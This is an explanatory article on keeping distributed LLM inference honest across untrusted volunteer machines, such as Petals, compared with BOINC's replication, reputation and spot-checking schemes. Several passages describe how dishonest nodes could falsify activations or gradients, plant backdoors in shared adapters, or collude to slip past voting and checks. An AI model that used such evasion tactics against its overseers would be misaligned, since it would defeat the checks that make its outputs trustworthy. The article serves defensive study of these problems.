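# Can a model served across untrusted volunteer machines be kept honest?

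## How a model runs on strangers' machines and what can go wrong

A large language model continues a text by using billions of stored numbers, called weights, to compute which word is likely to come next. The largest models with public weights do not fit on an ordinary computer. BLOOM, which the BigScience research project released in 2022, has 176 billion weights and takes up 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. The graphics processor (GPU) in a gaming PC has 8 gigabytes of memory, or a few times that. Volunteers can run such a model by pooling their machines. Each machine holds a slice of the model, and a request passes over the internet from one machine to the next to produce an answer.

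*PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) introduced Petals, the best-known system of this kind. Anyone with a suitable GPU can join, and nobody vets them, so a node (a computer that does part of the work, whose owner the user may not know) can return wrong numbers. A user who lacks the hardware to run the model cannot check the result by redoing the calculation. Proposed remedies include giving the same job to several nodes, recomputing random samples and proving the computation cryptographically. How well each of these works depends on what a node receives, keeps and sends on.

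### One request through Petals

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table, called the embedding table, gives each token a list of numbers (14,336 of them in BLOOM). The list then goes through the model's layers in order (70 in BLOOM). Each layer uses its own weights to compute a new list of the same length. These intermediate lists are called activations. The model uses the last one to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a rule such as "take the most likely" picks the next token. The process then repeats with the new token added, so the model can't start on the fifth token of an answer until it has the fourth. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) points out that the batching that keeps every machine busy during training therefore does not carry over to generation.

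Each layer also uses information from the earlier tokens. For this it needs two further lists per token, the "keys" and "values", which the machine running the layer stores because recomputing them at every step would be slow. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) estimates that they take up 9.6 gigabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens in a model the size of GPT-3. A node halfway through someone's conversation therefore holds keys and values that no other node has.

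Petals splits the model between layers. Each node runs a group of consecutive layers, called a stage, and this arrangement is called pipeline parallelism. Stages exchange only activations, which one machine sends to one other in amounts of around 100 kilobytes. Splitting each layer across machines would instead require all of them to exchange results inside every layer, and *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) rules that out over internet connections.

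A request then runs as follows:

1. The client, which is the user's own computer, holds only the embedding table (under 3% of BLOOM's weights). It consults a shared directory of which nodes hold which layers and picks the chain with the shortest expected time. For this it uses the computing speeds that the nodes report about themselves and the network delays that it has measured.
2. The client turns the prompt into lists of numbers and sends them to the first node.
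3. The node runs its stage, adds the new keys and values to its cache, and sends the resulting activations to the next node, with a copy to the client.
4. When the last node's activations arrive, the client computes the probabilities, picks a token and sends that token's numbers into the chain. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the answer is complete.

BLOOM produced 0.83 tokens per second when run across 14 privately owned and university machines in Europe and North America. A single computer that keeps fetching layers from its main memory could in theory produce at most 0.18 tokens per second.

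The client keeps copies of the activations because volunteers switch their machines off, and a node's cache is lost when the node disappears. The client bans the missing node, finds another with the same layers, and replays the stored activations so that the replacement can rebuild the cache. In a test with a smaller version of BLOOM, where 1% of transfers failed, Borzunov and colleagues got 2.17 tokens per second on a 1,024-token text, while the ordinary method of starting over after each failure did not finish within an hour.

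Petals' developers write that users get "the same correctness guarantees as when running locally". This is true if nodes either answer correctly or do not answer. A node that promptly returns wrong activations does not trigger the system's recovery from failed nodes. Petals' design includes checksums, short values computed from the activations, but these only confirm that the client and the next node received the same numbers, which may be wrong. Later nodes compute their keys and values from the wrong activations and use them for the rest of the session. If one of those nodes drops out, the client's stored copies pass the error to its replacement.

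Petals is no longer under much development. Its newest packaged release, version 2.2.0.post1, is from 2023, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, dates the last change to the repository to September 2024, although the Petals website still invites volunteers. Other projects have continued to develop the design. *Parallax* (2025) adds central scheduling to the same kind of pipeline. BloomBee, the system in the 2026 paper on communication, compresses and reorganises the data sent between stages, and achieves up to 1.76 times the throughput of its baselines, which include Petals.

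### Fine-tuning through other people's nodes

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for some purpose. Doing it to all of BLOOM's weights would take almost 3 terabytes of GPU memory, so people usually leave the weights as they are and train a small set of additional ones, an adapter. The commonest kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W*, LoRA has it multiply by

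$$W + BA,$$

where *B* is a tall, thin matrix and *A* a short, wide one, and training changes only *A* and *B*. A square matrix of BLOOM's width contains about 205 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* eight rows, the pair contains about 229,000.

In Petals, clients own whatever they train, and nodes never change the layers they host. The simplest case is the "soft prompt", a few trainable lists of numbers that the client puts in front of the embedded text. The client sends a batch of training examples through the chain, receives the last activations, and computes the loss, a measure of how far the output is from the desired one. It then needs the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each trainable number changed slightly. To get it, the client sends the gradient for the last activations back through the chain in reverse order. Each node computes the gradient for its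 own input and passes that back, until the client has the gradient for the soft prompt and can adjust the prompt. Because the hosted layers don't change, many clients can train different things on the same machines at once. A failure is also easier to repair than in generation, since there is no cache to rebuild and the client just repeats the pass.

This protects the shared model from the clients. It does not protect a client from the nodes. Every number that shapes the soft prompt has been through every machine in the chain, first as activations and then as gradients. (The text of the examples is exposed too: whoever runs the first layers can reconstruct the input, and the project advises people with sensitive data to use only nodes they trust.)

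Borzunov and colleagues also encouraged users to publish their adapters on the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository of models, where others can find them by tag. Some of these adapters then run on the nodes, because a LoRA adapter acts inside the model's layers and the machine that runs a layer must also do the adapter's arithmetic. From version 2.0.0, according to release notes mirrored by the security company Safety, a node can load LoRA adapters in advance and a client can switch one on by name. The example in the notes is Guanaco, which turns the LLaMA model into an instruction-following chatbot. A client that uses an adapter this way relies on the node to hold the right layers and the right adapter, and on a stranger to have trained the adapter in good faith.

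### Networks that divide the work differently

Some volunteer networks do not split the model. In Gaia, which *Trust, But Verify* (Yuan, Campoy and colleagues, 2025) describes, each participant runs a complete model, often a customised one, and answers whole requests, so no activations travel between strangers. The risk is that a node runs a different model from the one it has advertised. If an answer is wrong, it is clear which node produced it. However, every participant needs a machine big enough for the entire model, which is the limit that Petals was meant to remove.

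In federated learning and related methods, each node has a full copy of the model and trains on its own data to produce an update or an adapter, which the network merges with those from other nodes. A merging rule can compare many updates to the same weights and discount outliers. A pipeline doesn't allow this comparison, because each node holds different layers and passes its output to the next node. *Position*, a 2024 paper on the robustness of pipeline training, argues that defences from federated learning therefore do not transfer directly, and that false activations and gradients need their own detection methods.

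Some software, such as Mesh LLM (McKelvey, 2026), automatically chooses whether to run a model on the user's machine, send the request to one other machine or split the model across several. The number of untrusted machines a user is exposed to can therefore change from one request to the next.

### The failures a check has to catch

Computer scientists call a node Byzantine if it may deviate from its instructions in any way, through fault or intent. The term is useful because it applies whatever the motive, but it covers deviations that look quite different from the outside.

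A GPU with a memory fault can return wrong numbers without its owner knowing. Nodes can also cheat to save work. Borzunov and colleagues noted in 2022 that if the network rewards its volunteers, a node has a reason to collect the reward without doing the calculation. A subtler way to cheat is to secretly run a model that needs fewer resources, for instance the same layers at lower precision. Users are unlikely to notice this from the quality of the answers. When the Petals developers openly cut BLOOM from 16 to 8 bits per weight to save memory, its average score on three benchmarks went from 70.1 to 70.3. Their later step from 8 to 4 bits roughly doubled the speed of generation, with what the release notes call a relatively small loss of quality.

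A node may also alter activations to influence what other people's models write, which is the other motive in the 2022 paper. The output could still look perfectly fluent. During fine-tuning, a node can instead return false gradients, which do their damage more slowly. The client ends up with an adapter that performs worse or behaves differently, keeps it after the session ends, and may publish it.

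An adapter can also contain a backdoor from the start. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker; on all other inputs the adapter works as advertised. Checks on computation can't detect it, because every node can apply the adapter honestly and recomputing the work would confirm each number. Detecting a backdoor requires examining the adapter itself.

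Any of these problems is harder to handle when one party runs many nodes under different names, called Sybil identities. Open networks are prone to them because new names are easy to create. They undermine every method that counts votes or assumes that two nodes have different owners.

### Why a chain is fragile

Suppose each node is honest with probability 0.98, independently of the others. In a network like Gaia, where one node answers the whole request, the client has a 98% chance of getting an honest node. A pipeline of *n* nodes is honest only if all of them are, which has probability $0.98^n$. For 10 nodes that is about 0.82, so nearly one request in five passes through at least one dishonest node. For a 10-node pipeline to be honest with probability 0.98, each node would have to be honest with probability 0.998.

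Real chains can be longer. With 8 gigabytes of GPU memory per node, BLOOM needs 44 nodes at 16 bits per weight and 22 at 8 bits. On the same assumption, the chance that every node is honest is 0.41 with 44 nodes and 0.64 with 22. Compressing the model, which was meant to save memory and time, therefore also improves security by reducing the number of nodes that must be honest.

The independence assumption can overstate some risks and understate others. Petals clients choose nodes for speed, not at random. If one person owns most of the dishonest nodes, those nodes may be concentrated in a few chains, so more of the other chains are fully honest than the formula predicts. But that person's machines can then be in two chains that the client believes are unrelated, and return the same false result.

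A dishonest node also has many chances to cheat. Generating a 500-token answer through ten stages produces 5,000 separate results, and because each token depends on the earlier ones, a single false result can change everything after it.

### Noticing, attributing, answering correctly

A client can detect an error without knowing which node caused it, and it can know both without having a correct answer. Borzunov and colleagues suggest sending the same data through several chains that share no nodes and comparing the outputs. If a client uses two chains of ten nodes and the outputs disagree, it knows there is an error, but it can't tell which of the twenty nodes is to blame and has no answer to rely on. A third chain would probably settle the answer by two to one, but any of the ten nodes in the outvoted chain could still be at fault.

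The same paper proposes "validators" that would test nodes with requests disguised as ordinary ones. They could identify a bad node and ban it, but some users would already have accepted its output. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but not for someone who needs a particular answer to be right.

Attribution, or finding the node responsible for an error, makes it possible to penalize or exclude that node. Petals has let clients avoid particular nodes since version 2.1.0, but the user has to supply their identifiers. With a method that only reports an error somewhere in the chain, the user doesn't know which identifiers to supply.

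### Why honest machines disagree

All comparisons run into the same difficulty: two honest nodes can return different numbers for the same job.

Computers store only a limited number of digits and round off the rest. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with a format of three significant digits, in which 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because of this rounding, two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get different sums without either making a mistake. In the same format, adding 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1000, because 1004 is rounded to 1000 after each addition. Adding the two fours first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

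The formats that language models use are finer, but still coarse enough that the order of addition can change the result. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, whose true sum is 1.0043. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, adding them in that order gives about 1.0078, while adding 1.0 second gives exactly 1. Both orders give the same result in FP32, a 32-bit format that uses twice the memory per number.

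A layer adds up thousands of products, and a GPU splits such a sum into parts that it computes in parallel. Researchers disagree about why the split varies. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) and Yuan, Li and colleagues include the scheduling of parallel threads among the causes. Thinking Machines reject this for the operations that a language model uses to generate text, because they repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on one GPU and got identical bits every time. They attribute the variation mainly to batch size, the number of requests a machine processes together, because the software splits the sums differently for different batch sizes. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation. If they are right, a verifier (whoever checks a node's work) could in principle reproduce a result bit for bit with the same GPU model, software and batch. Volunteer networks rarely meet these conditions.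 The 14 machines in the Petals test, for example, had five different GPU models.

Usually the differences are tiny and the most likely token stays the same. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues report, the first run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The runs therefore produced different words, and the texts differed from that point on. The group ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always taking the most likely token. For one of them, a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations in BF16, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32 both figures were zero.

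Comparing finished texts is therefore a poor test of honesty, at least for long answers. Comparing activations exactly doesn't work either. In 2022 Borzunov and colleagues suggested that nodes publish a cryptographic hash of their inputs and outputs, so that anyone with the inputs could check the result. A hash is a short value that changes completely when a single digit of the data changes, so an honest node will often fail the check if the checker's GPU is different and rounds differently. A usable comparison has to allow for ordinary rounding differences up to some tolerance, but a false result within that tolerance will also pass.

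## Giving the same job to several machines

Scientists who borrow volunteers' computers have dealt with wrong results for decades. They usually use replication, which means giving the same job to several machines and comparing the results. Many of their projects run on the BOINC platform, which hands out jobs in climate research, drug discovery, astronomy and other fields. BOINC's basic assumption is that everything except the project's own servers may be unreliable, or even malicious, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013).

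### How a science grid accepts a result

Einstein@Home uses BOINC to look for gravitational waves and pulsars. In 2013 it handled each job like this:

1. The server makes two copies of the job and sends them to computers that belong to different volunteers, usually with a deadline of two weeks.
2. When both results are back, a program called the validator compares them.
3. If they agree, the server keeps one as the official result and gives both volunteers credit, the points by which they are ranked.
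4. If they disagree, or if one computer crashes or misses the deadline, the server sends another copy to yet another volunteer. It goes on doing so until it has two valid results that match.

A project's quorum is the number of matching results it requires. Einstein@Home used a quorum of three in its first year and two after that. A project can also send more copies than the quorum needs, which wastes some computing but shortens the wait. In an example from BOINC's documentation, the server sends three copies and needs two matching results. Two arrive by time 8, finishing the job, so the third, which arrives at time 10, isn't needed.

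What counts as a match depends on the calculation. SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope data for signs of alien technology, accepted two results if their frequencies agreed within 0.1 hertz and quantities such as power agreed within 1%. Its developers allowed these small differences because different processors round numbers differently. *SETI@home* (2025) attributes some wrong results to volunteers running their processors too fast or too hot, bugs in some versions of the program, and people hacking the software to collect credit for work they hadn't done.

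Matching answers mean little if the answer is easy to guess. *BOINC* (2019) gives the example of testing whether numbers are prime. If nearly every number gets the same result, a dishonest machine can return that result without calculating anything and will usually agree with the honest machine. To prevent this, the program can also return output that depends on the intermediate steps.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

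Suppose a project needs *m* matching results out of at most 2*m* − 1. Each result is wrong with probability φ, independently of the others, and, to be pessimistic, all wrong results for a job are the same. The probability that the project accepts a wrong result is then

$$\varepsilon = \sum_{j=m}^{2m-1} \binom{2m-1}{j}\, \varphi^{j} (1-\varphi)^{2m-1-j}.$$

The sum adds up the chances of every outcome in which the wrong results have a majority. With three copies, *m* is 2 and the formula shrinks to

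$$\varepsilon = 3\varphi^2(1-\varphi) + \varphi^3.$$

If 1% of results are wrong, at least two of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, which makes errors more than thirty times rarer than with a single copy. The real figure should be lower still, since two machines that fail by accident will seldom produce the same wrong number. A third copy can't change the outcome when the first two agree, so the server can send it only when they disagree. At an error rate of 1%, that happens for about one job in fifty, so the server sends an average of 2.02 copies per job.

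If 20% of the nodes belong to one group whose members always return the same wrong answer, φ is 0.2 and the formula gives 0.104, so the project accepts a wrong answer on about one job in ten. In 4% of jobs, the first two copies both go to group members and their answers match. In another 6.4%, the first two answers disagree and the third copy goes to a group member, whose wrong answer wins the vote. Adding copies reduces the error rate slowly, and with eleven copies the group still wins 1.2% of the votes.

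### How often volunteers' machines are wrong

Which of these two calculations applies depends on how real machines fail. Kondo, Araujo and colleagues (2006), in *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids*, made what they believed was the first measurement. They ran a BOINC project called XtremLab, whose program did simple arithmetic continuously and sent in a file every ten minutes recording how much it had done. Between April and July 2006 they collected 2.2 million files from about 4,400 machines, and they analysed the roughly 600 machines that had contributed more than a week of computing time.

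About 35% of the machines returned at least one bad file, but on average only 0.2% of a machine's files were bad. For the worst machine, the figure was 9.8%. A tenth of the machines that made errors caused 70% of all errors.

With an error rate of 0.2% and a quorum of two, the voting formula gives about 12 wrong results per million. Kondo and colleagues were aiming for 10 per million, which would give a computation of 1,000 jobs at most a 1% chance of containing an error. Requiring two matching results therefore comes close to a demanding standard, but it uses up half the grid's capacity.

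Blacklisting, or excluding machines that have erred, takes less computing than replication but is cruder. If a project excluded every machine that ever made a mistake, it would lose about 40% of its valid output, because most of those machines are nearly always right. If it excluded only the worst tenth of them, it would remove 70% of the errors and lose less than 5% of the output, but it is hard to know in advance which machines those are. About half of the machines that erred in a given week or month had not erred in the one before. A good record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, which is a problem for any method that relies on records. Replication avoids this problem because it checks each result separately.

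XtremLab checked only whether each file had the right format and possible values. It did not compare copies, so a wrong but plausible number would have passed, and the 0.2% figure may be too low. The group also found no sign that pairs of machines tended to err in the same ten minutes. That supports the independence assumption for overheating processors, but it is little evidence about people who cheat together, since nobody could tell which errors, if any, were deliberate.

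### Comparing only machines that round alike

A tolerance like SETI@home's works if small rounding differences stay small. In many physical simulations, they grow until results from two honest machines have little in common. BOINC's documentation page *Job replication* lists alternatives. A project can skip replication if it has another way to recognise a wrong result, such as checking that a simulation conserves energy. It can choose compilers and mathematical libraries that make every machine return identical bits, but this is difficult and usually slows the program down. Or it can accept the differences and compare results only between machines of the same type.

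BOINC calls this last option homogeneous redundancy. The project sorts its volunteers' computers into classes whose members return identical results for its program. The first copy of a job can go to any computer, but the server sends further copies only to computers in the same class. The validator can then require results to match exactly, without allowing a margin of difference that a false result could fall within. A related setting keeps all copies of a job on the same version of the program, so that the validator never compares a result from a GPU with one from an ordinary processor.

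The method needs an accurate list of classes. BOINC's *Homogeneous Redundancy* describes two ready-made lists, one with about 15 classes and one with about 80, based on operating system and processor type. According to the page, last edited in March 2026, these lists don't reflect current processors. Projects can write their own, either by starting with many classes and merging those whose results agree, or by starting with few and splitting them when validation fails. If all the jobs waiting on the server are tied to one class, computers in the other classes get no work, so BOINC has a separate mechanism to prevent that.

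### Fewer copies for machines with good records

Basic replication takes up at least half of a grid's capacity. Since most machines nearly always return correct results, BOINC introduced adaptive replication, which checks machines less often as their record improves. The server counts how many consecutive results from a machine have been confirmed by a second copy of the job. Once the count passes a threshold, the server replicates only a random share of that machine's jobs, and the share falls towards zero as the count rises. It keeps a separate count for each version of the program, because a computer with a sound processor may have a faulty graphics card. At SETI@home, a machine that failed a check lost its trusted status until it had returned a number of valid results. The overhead there fell from half the capacity to a few percent.

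A volunteer quoted an older version of the rule in the forum thread *Scheduling configurations updated* (ignasi, 2009). Each machine started with an estimated error rate of 0.1. BOINC multiplied the estimate by 0.95 after every correct result and added 0.1 after every incorrect one. A new machine needed 14 correct results to get below 0.05. If it then made an error, it needed another 22 to get back below 0.05.

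*BOINC* states that adaptive replication keeps accepted errors rare even if some volunteers are malicious. Measurements by Kondo and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because a machine can run without errors for days and then fail in bursts. A dishonest node can do the same on purpose. Random checks will probably catch it if it keeps cheating, but by then the project may have accepted a number of false results without checking them on a second machine.

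*Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) examines how much replication is enough to deter a cheat. If a project replicates a share of its jobs at random, the chance of catching a false result is that share multiplied by the proportion of nodes not colluding with the cheat. Where up to 5% of nodes may be colluding, replicating 52.6% of jobs catches half of the false results. This helps only if the cheat loses something by being caught and the project can tolerate the remaining errors.

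Not every project can rely on a single result from a reliable machine. In *Quorum of one?*, an undated thread on the Einstein@Home forum, a volunteer asked why the project didn't trust its reliable machines as others did. A reply signed "BM" gave a different reason for each of the project's three searches. The scientific collaboration behind the gravitational-wave search had discussed the idea at least twice and voted strongly against it. The search for radio pulsars ran largely on GPUs and produced invalid results at twenty times the rate of the other searches. Astronomers also used its results directly to decide where to point telescopes again, so a false result would have wasted observing time. The program for the third and newest search wasn't yet dependable enough.

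Another participant objected that runs which fail outright are easy to spot, and suggested studying whether runs that finish normally ever give different results. That is the right thing to measure, though the answer would apply only to the machines and programs studied. *Results from an Einstein@Home search for continuous gravitational waves from Cassiopeia A* (2019) describes a later search that still used redundancy to validate its results. The search had 3 million jobs of about 8 processor-hours each, not counting repeats. If each job ran twice, the repeats took about 24 million processor-hours.

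### Sending copies until the lead is large enough

Adaptive replication saves work by judging the machines. Brun, Bang and colleagues, in *Self-Adapting Reliability in Distributed Software Systems*, instead judge each job by how much its results disagree, and need no records at all. In their method, iterative redundancy, the project chooses a lead *d*. The server sends out *d* copies. If all the results agree, it accepts them. Otherwise it sends just as many more copies as would bring the commonest answer *d* ahead of the rest if they all supported it, and it repeats this until some answer has that lead. When every node is right with probability *r* and all wrong answers are the same, the accepted answer is right with probability

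$$\frac{r^d}{r^d + (1-r)^d}.$$

Only the lead matters. Four results against none are as convincing as ten against six.

Brun and colleagues give the example of nodes that are right only 70% of the time. A plain majority vote needs 19 copies to be right in 97% of jobs. If the server stops as soon as one answer has ten votes, it needs 14.2 copies on average. With iterative redundancy, the server stops once one answer leads by four votes, which gives the same reliability with an average of 9.4 copies. The researchers also built the method into BOINC and ran it on 200 machines around the world, which they had set to return false results 30% of the time. Iterative redundancy again gave the most reliability for a given amount of work.

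Volunteers' machines are usually far better than that, so there is less to gain. With a quorum of two, BOINC can already hold back the third copy until the first two disagree, and a comparison needs at least two copies. The method also takes longer, because the server has to wait for each round of results before deciding whether to send another. In simulations, jobs took 1.4 to 2.8 times as long as when the server sent all copies at once. The delay matters little to a science project, since its volunteers work on other jobs in the meantime.

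The formula allows for wrong nodes giving the same answer, so it covers some collusion. It still assumes that nodes are wrong independently and that the server picks them at random. If one party controls most of the nodes that receive a job, a larger lead only makes the false answer look more certain.

### Nodes that return the same wrong answer

Assigning jobs at random gives some protection. Suppose colluding nodes want to stay hidden, so they return a false result only when they hold every copy of a job. If each job has two copies, a colluder with one copy will find that the group also holds the other one time in five when the group controls 20% of the nodes, and one time in fifty when it controls 2%. The rest of the time, the colluder has to do the work honestly. *Probabilistic Byzantine Tolerance for Cloud Computing* argues more generally that such nodes must contribute a great deal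 of useful computation for every success. A small group therefore does limited harm, but the project gets no hint that the group exists, because the copies agree even when the result is false.

Several researchers have tried to identify groups of colluding nodes from the history of votes. In *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms*, Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues (2009) send out three copies of every job and wait to decide which results to accept until each node has returned about 30, which they expect to take a week or two in a project like Einstein@Home. They first use statistics to identify nodes that fail independently, since these often lose votes. They then suspect pairs of nodes that outvoted a third that seems sound, and send the disputed jobs to nodes they have judged honest. In simulations with an honest majority, this cut the number of accepted errors at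 least tenfold, with less than one extra copy per job. In the hardest case, 40% of the nodes colluded but cheated only rarely, and about one result in a thousand was still wrong.

These simulated colluders didn't know about the method. Silaghi and colleagues concede that nodes which did know could choose to cheat only when they held all three copies of a job. No vote would then go against them, so the method would never find them. The group has no answer to this but considers it unlikely. It also notes that the opportunity is limited, since nodes that make up 40% of a grid hold all three copies of 6.4% of its jobs.

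Canon, Jeannot and Weissman, in *A Dynamic Approach for Characterizing Collusion in Desktop Grids*, criticise that reliance on secrecy and propose algorithms that can be public. One starts with each node in a group of its own. It merges groups that have agreed in enough jobs without ever disagreeing, and splits a group when two of its members return different results. It treats the largest group as honest, so it would be wrong if colluders ever became the largest group. Canon and colleagues tested it using real records of when volunteers' computers were switched on and simulated cheats. In a typical run, with 100 nodes of which 20 colluded half of the time, the algorithm sorted nearly all of them correctly within about ten hours. It failed to settle when only 2% of the nodes colluded, again half of the time, and it missed groups that colluded in just 1% of jobs. With a quorum of one, it had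 no results to compare.

*SERENE* (2024) applies the same idea to servers at the edge of a network. It periodically sends a test task to a pool of servers. If two sets of servers each agree among themselves but return different results, it concludes that some are colluding and begins to isolate them. This too depends on the false result being compared with a true one at some point. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) avoids this requirement by having the project verify a few answers itself, which is enough to deter workers who cheat to save effort, even if they collude.

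### What changes with a language model

The first obstacle is that running a second copy of every stage doubles the number of nodes needed. BLOOM at 16 bits per weight on 8-gigabyte cards would need 88 nodes instead of 44. With the same number of nodes, the network could serve only half as many users.

Where in the chain the client compares results also matters. Suppose a chain has ten stages, each node is honest with probability 0.98, and all false results match. If the client runs three separate chains and votes on their final outputs, each chain has a 0.18 probability of containing a dishonest node, and the voting formula gives a false majority in about 9% of cases. If the client instead votes after every stage, the chance of a false majority is 0.12% per stage and about 1.2% over all ten. Both arrangements use thirty nodes. Voting after every stage also stops an error before the next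 stage can build on it, but every stage has to wait for a vote.

Scientific projects can wait a long time for results, and Einstein@Home gives its volunteers two weeks, but someone chatting with a model wants at least a word every second. A 500-token answer that passes through ten stages needs 5,000 results, and for each one the client would have to wait for the slower of two nodes. If 1% of each node's results were wrong, about 100 of these comparisons would fail, and the answer would pause each time while a third node computed the result. The client could keep generating the answer and compare results afterwards, but then the user would read the text before it had been checked.

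A third result is harder to get in Petals than in BOINC. A BOINC job includes everything needed to run it, so any suitable computer can take it over. A node that joins a Petals chain partway through a conversation would first have to rebuild the keys and values for all the earlier tokens. Running a second copy from the start avoids this delay but uses memory on another machine for the whole conversation.

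The methods for science grids also rely on a trusted server that assigns jobs at random and records each machine's performance. The calculations about colluders don't hold for Petals because its clients choose nodes for speed, so a party with fast machines will appear in more chains than its share of the network. A client that uses the network for an hour also sees too few results to build the records that adaptive replication needs. BOINC's rule that copies go to different volunteers depends on the network's ability to detect one person posing as several, which is the problem of Sybil identities.

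Many chatbots choose each token at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often. Two honest nodes that each run a whole model, as in Gaia, will then give different answers to the same question, and a vote on the wording produces no majority. Giving both nodes the same random numbers removes this source of disagreement, but rounding differences can still change the text.

Comparing the outputs of several machines works better in a pipeline like Petals, because the client samples each token. Two copies of a stage that receive the same input should therefore return nearly the same activations, even when the sampling is random. Activations are also much harder to guess than a yes or a no, because they consist of thousands of numbers that depend on the whole calculation.

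The results still won't be identical, and homogeneous redundancy is unlikely to fix that. BOINC's ready-made classes cover operating systems and processors, but a language model runs on GPUs. A small network may not have two nodes with the same GPU for every stage. Even if it does, the classes would have to change from moment to moment if rounding depends on how many requests a machine is handling, as Thinking Machines argue.

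## Checking a random sample of the work

Replication repeats nearly every job. It takes less computation to check only some of a node's work, at unpredictable moments, and penalize the node if it fails. Sarmenta (2001) introduced this method, called spot-checking, in *Volunteer Computing* and calculated how many false results it lets through.

### Jobs with known answers

In Sarmenta's scheme, a central server hands out jobs in large batches. Now and then it slips in a job whose correct result it already knows or can find out later. If a node gets one of these wrong, the server discards everything the node has returned in that batch and gives the jobs to other nodes. It can also blacklist the node. Discarding the whole batch saves a great deal of work, because the server only has to catch the node once before the batch ends instead of finding each false result.

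If a share *q* of the jobs are checks, the total work grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *q*), which is 1.05 for 5% and 1.11 for 10%. Replication at least doubles the work. Checking also requires computing the correct answers. Sarmenta assumes that the server or a few fully trusted machines compute them, so he keeps *q* at 10% or less.

A node that returns *k* false results escapes only if none of them was for a check. The server therefore catches it with probability

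$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

When 5% of jobs are checks, a node that returns one false result has a 5% chance of failing a check. That chance rises to about 50% after 14 false results and 95% after 60.

For a language model, random checking works well against a volunteer who secretly runs a stage at lower precision to save effort, because doing so changes practically every result the node returns. A 500-token answer contains 500 results from each node, and if the network checked 5% of them at random, the node's chance of escaping detection would be less than one in a hundred billion. The same checks are unlikely to catch a node that alters one token in one conversation. To catch a single false result with 95% probability, a verifier has to check 95% of the work, which takes almost as much computation as replication.

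A heavy penalty might still deter occasional lies. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the penalty has to be more than 19 times what the node gains by lying, and a volunteer whose only stake is an account name has little to lose. Discarding results also comes too late for a chat user who has already acted on a false answer.

### How many false results remain

Suppose a share *f* of the nodes are dishonest, each of them cheats on a random share *s* of its jobs, and every node does *n* jobs in a batch, including checks. A dishonest node gets through the batch with probability $(1-qs)^n$. If the server blacklists every node that fails, the share of accepted results that are false is

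$$\varepsilon=\frac{s f(1-qs)^n}{(1-f)+f(1-qs)^n}.$$

The denominator is the share of all nodes, honest or not, that are still in the network at the end of the batch. The numerator is the share that are dishonest and still there, multiplied by how often they cheat. With 20% dishonest nodes, 10% checks and 50 jobs per node, the formula gives these error rates:

| Dishonest nodes cheat on | False results without checks | False results with checks |
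|---|---|---|
| every job | 20% | 0.13% |
| one job in five | 4% | 1.7% |
| one job in fifty | 0.4% | 0.37% |

Checking removes more than 99% of the errors from nodes that always cheat, but less than 10% of the errors from nodes that cheat about once per batch.

Sarmenta also derives a limit that holds however often the dishonest nodes cheat:

$$\varepsilon<\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1}{qne},$$

where *e* is about 2.718. In the example this is 1.8%. The limit shrinks as batches get longer, but only because the same number of errors is spread over more jobs. Each dishonest node can still be expected to get up to 1/(*qe*) false results accepted per batch, which is about 4 with 10% checks and 7 with 5%. A physics project with millions of jobs may not notice them. Seven false results in the wrong conversations could do real harm.

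These figures also depend on the blacklist working. If nodes can come back under a new name after every *l* jobs, the limit becomes roughly *f*/(*ql*). With *l* at 10, that is 20% in the example, no better than with no checks. Sarmenta suggests making new identities slow to obtain, or admitting newcomers only when the next batch starts. The server could also keep sending jobs to a node that has failed a check and ignore the answers, so that the node's owner doesn't find out it was caught.

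### Combining a node's record with votes

Sarmenta's next idea, credibility, counts the checks a node passes as well as those it fails. A node's credibility is the estimated probability that its results are correct. A newcomer gets 1 − *f*, where *f* is now the largest share of dishonest nodes that the server is prepared to assume. If the server doesn't rely on a blacklist, the estimate after *k* passed checks is 1 − *f*/*k*. If *f* is 0.2, credibility is 0.8 for a newcomer, 0.967 after six checks and 0.999 after 200. The formula is partly a rule of thumb, based on the fact that a node that cheats on one job in *k* would be caught after about *k* checks on average.

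The server then sets a threshold, say 0.999, and accepts a result once its credibility gets there. One result from a node with 200 passed checks is enough. When two nodes with credibilities $c_1$ and $c_2$ return the same result, its credibility is

$$\frac{c_1c_2}{c_1c_2+(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}.$$

For two nodes that have each passed six checks, this comes to 0.9988, so the server sends out another copy. With seven checks each, it is 0.9991, and the server accepts the result. The server also considers nodes' records when their results disagree. In an example from the thesis, two nodes with 6 and 125 passed checks agree on one result, a third with 3 returns another, and the pair's result has a credibility of 0.9992. If all nodes had the same credibility, only the number of votes by which one result led would matter, as in the iterative redundancy of Brun and colleagues.

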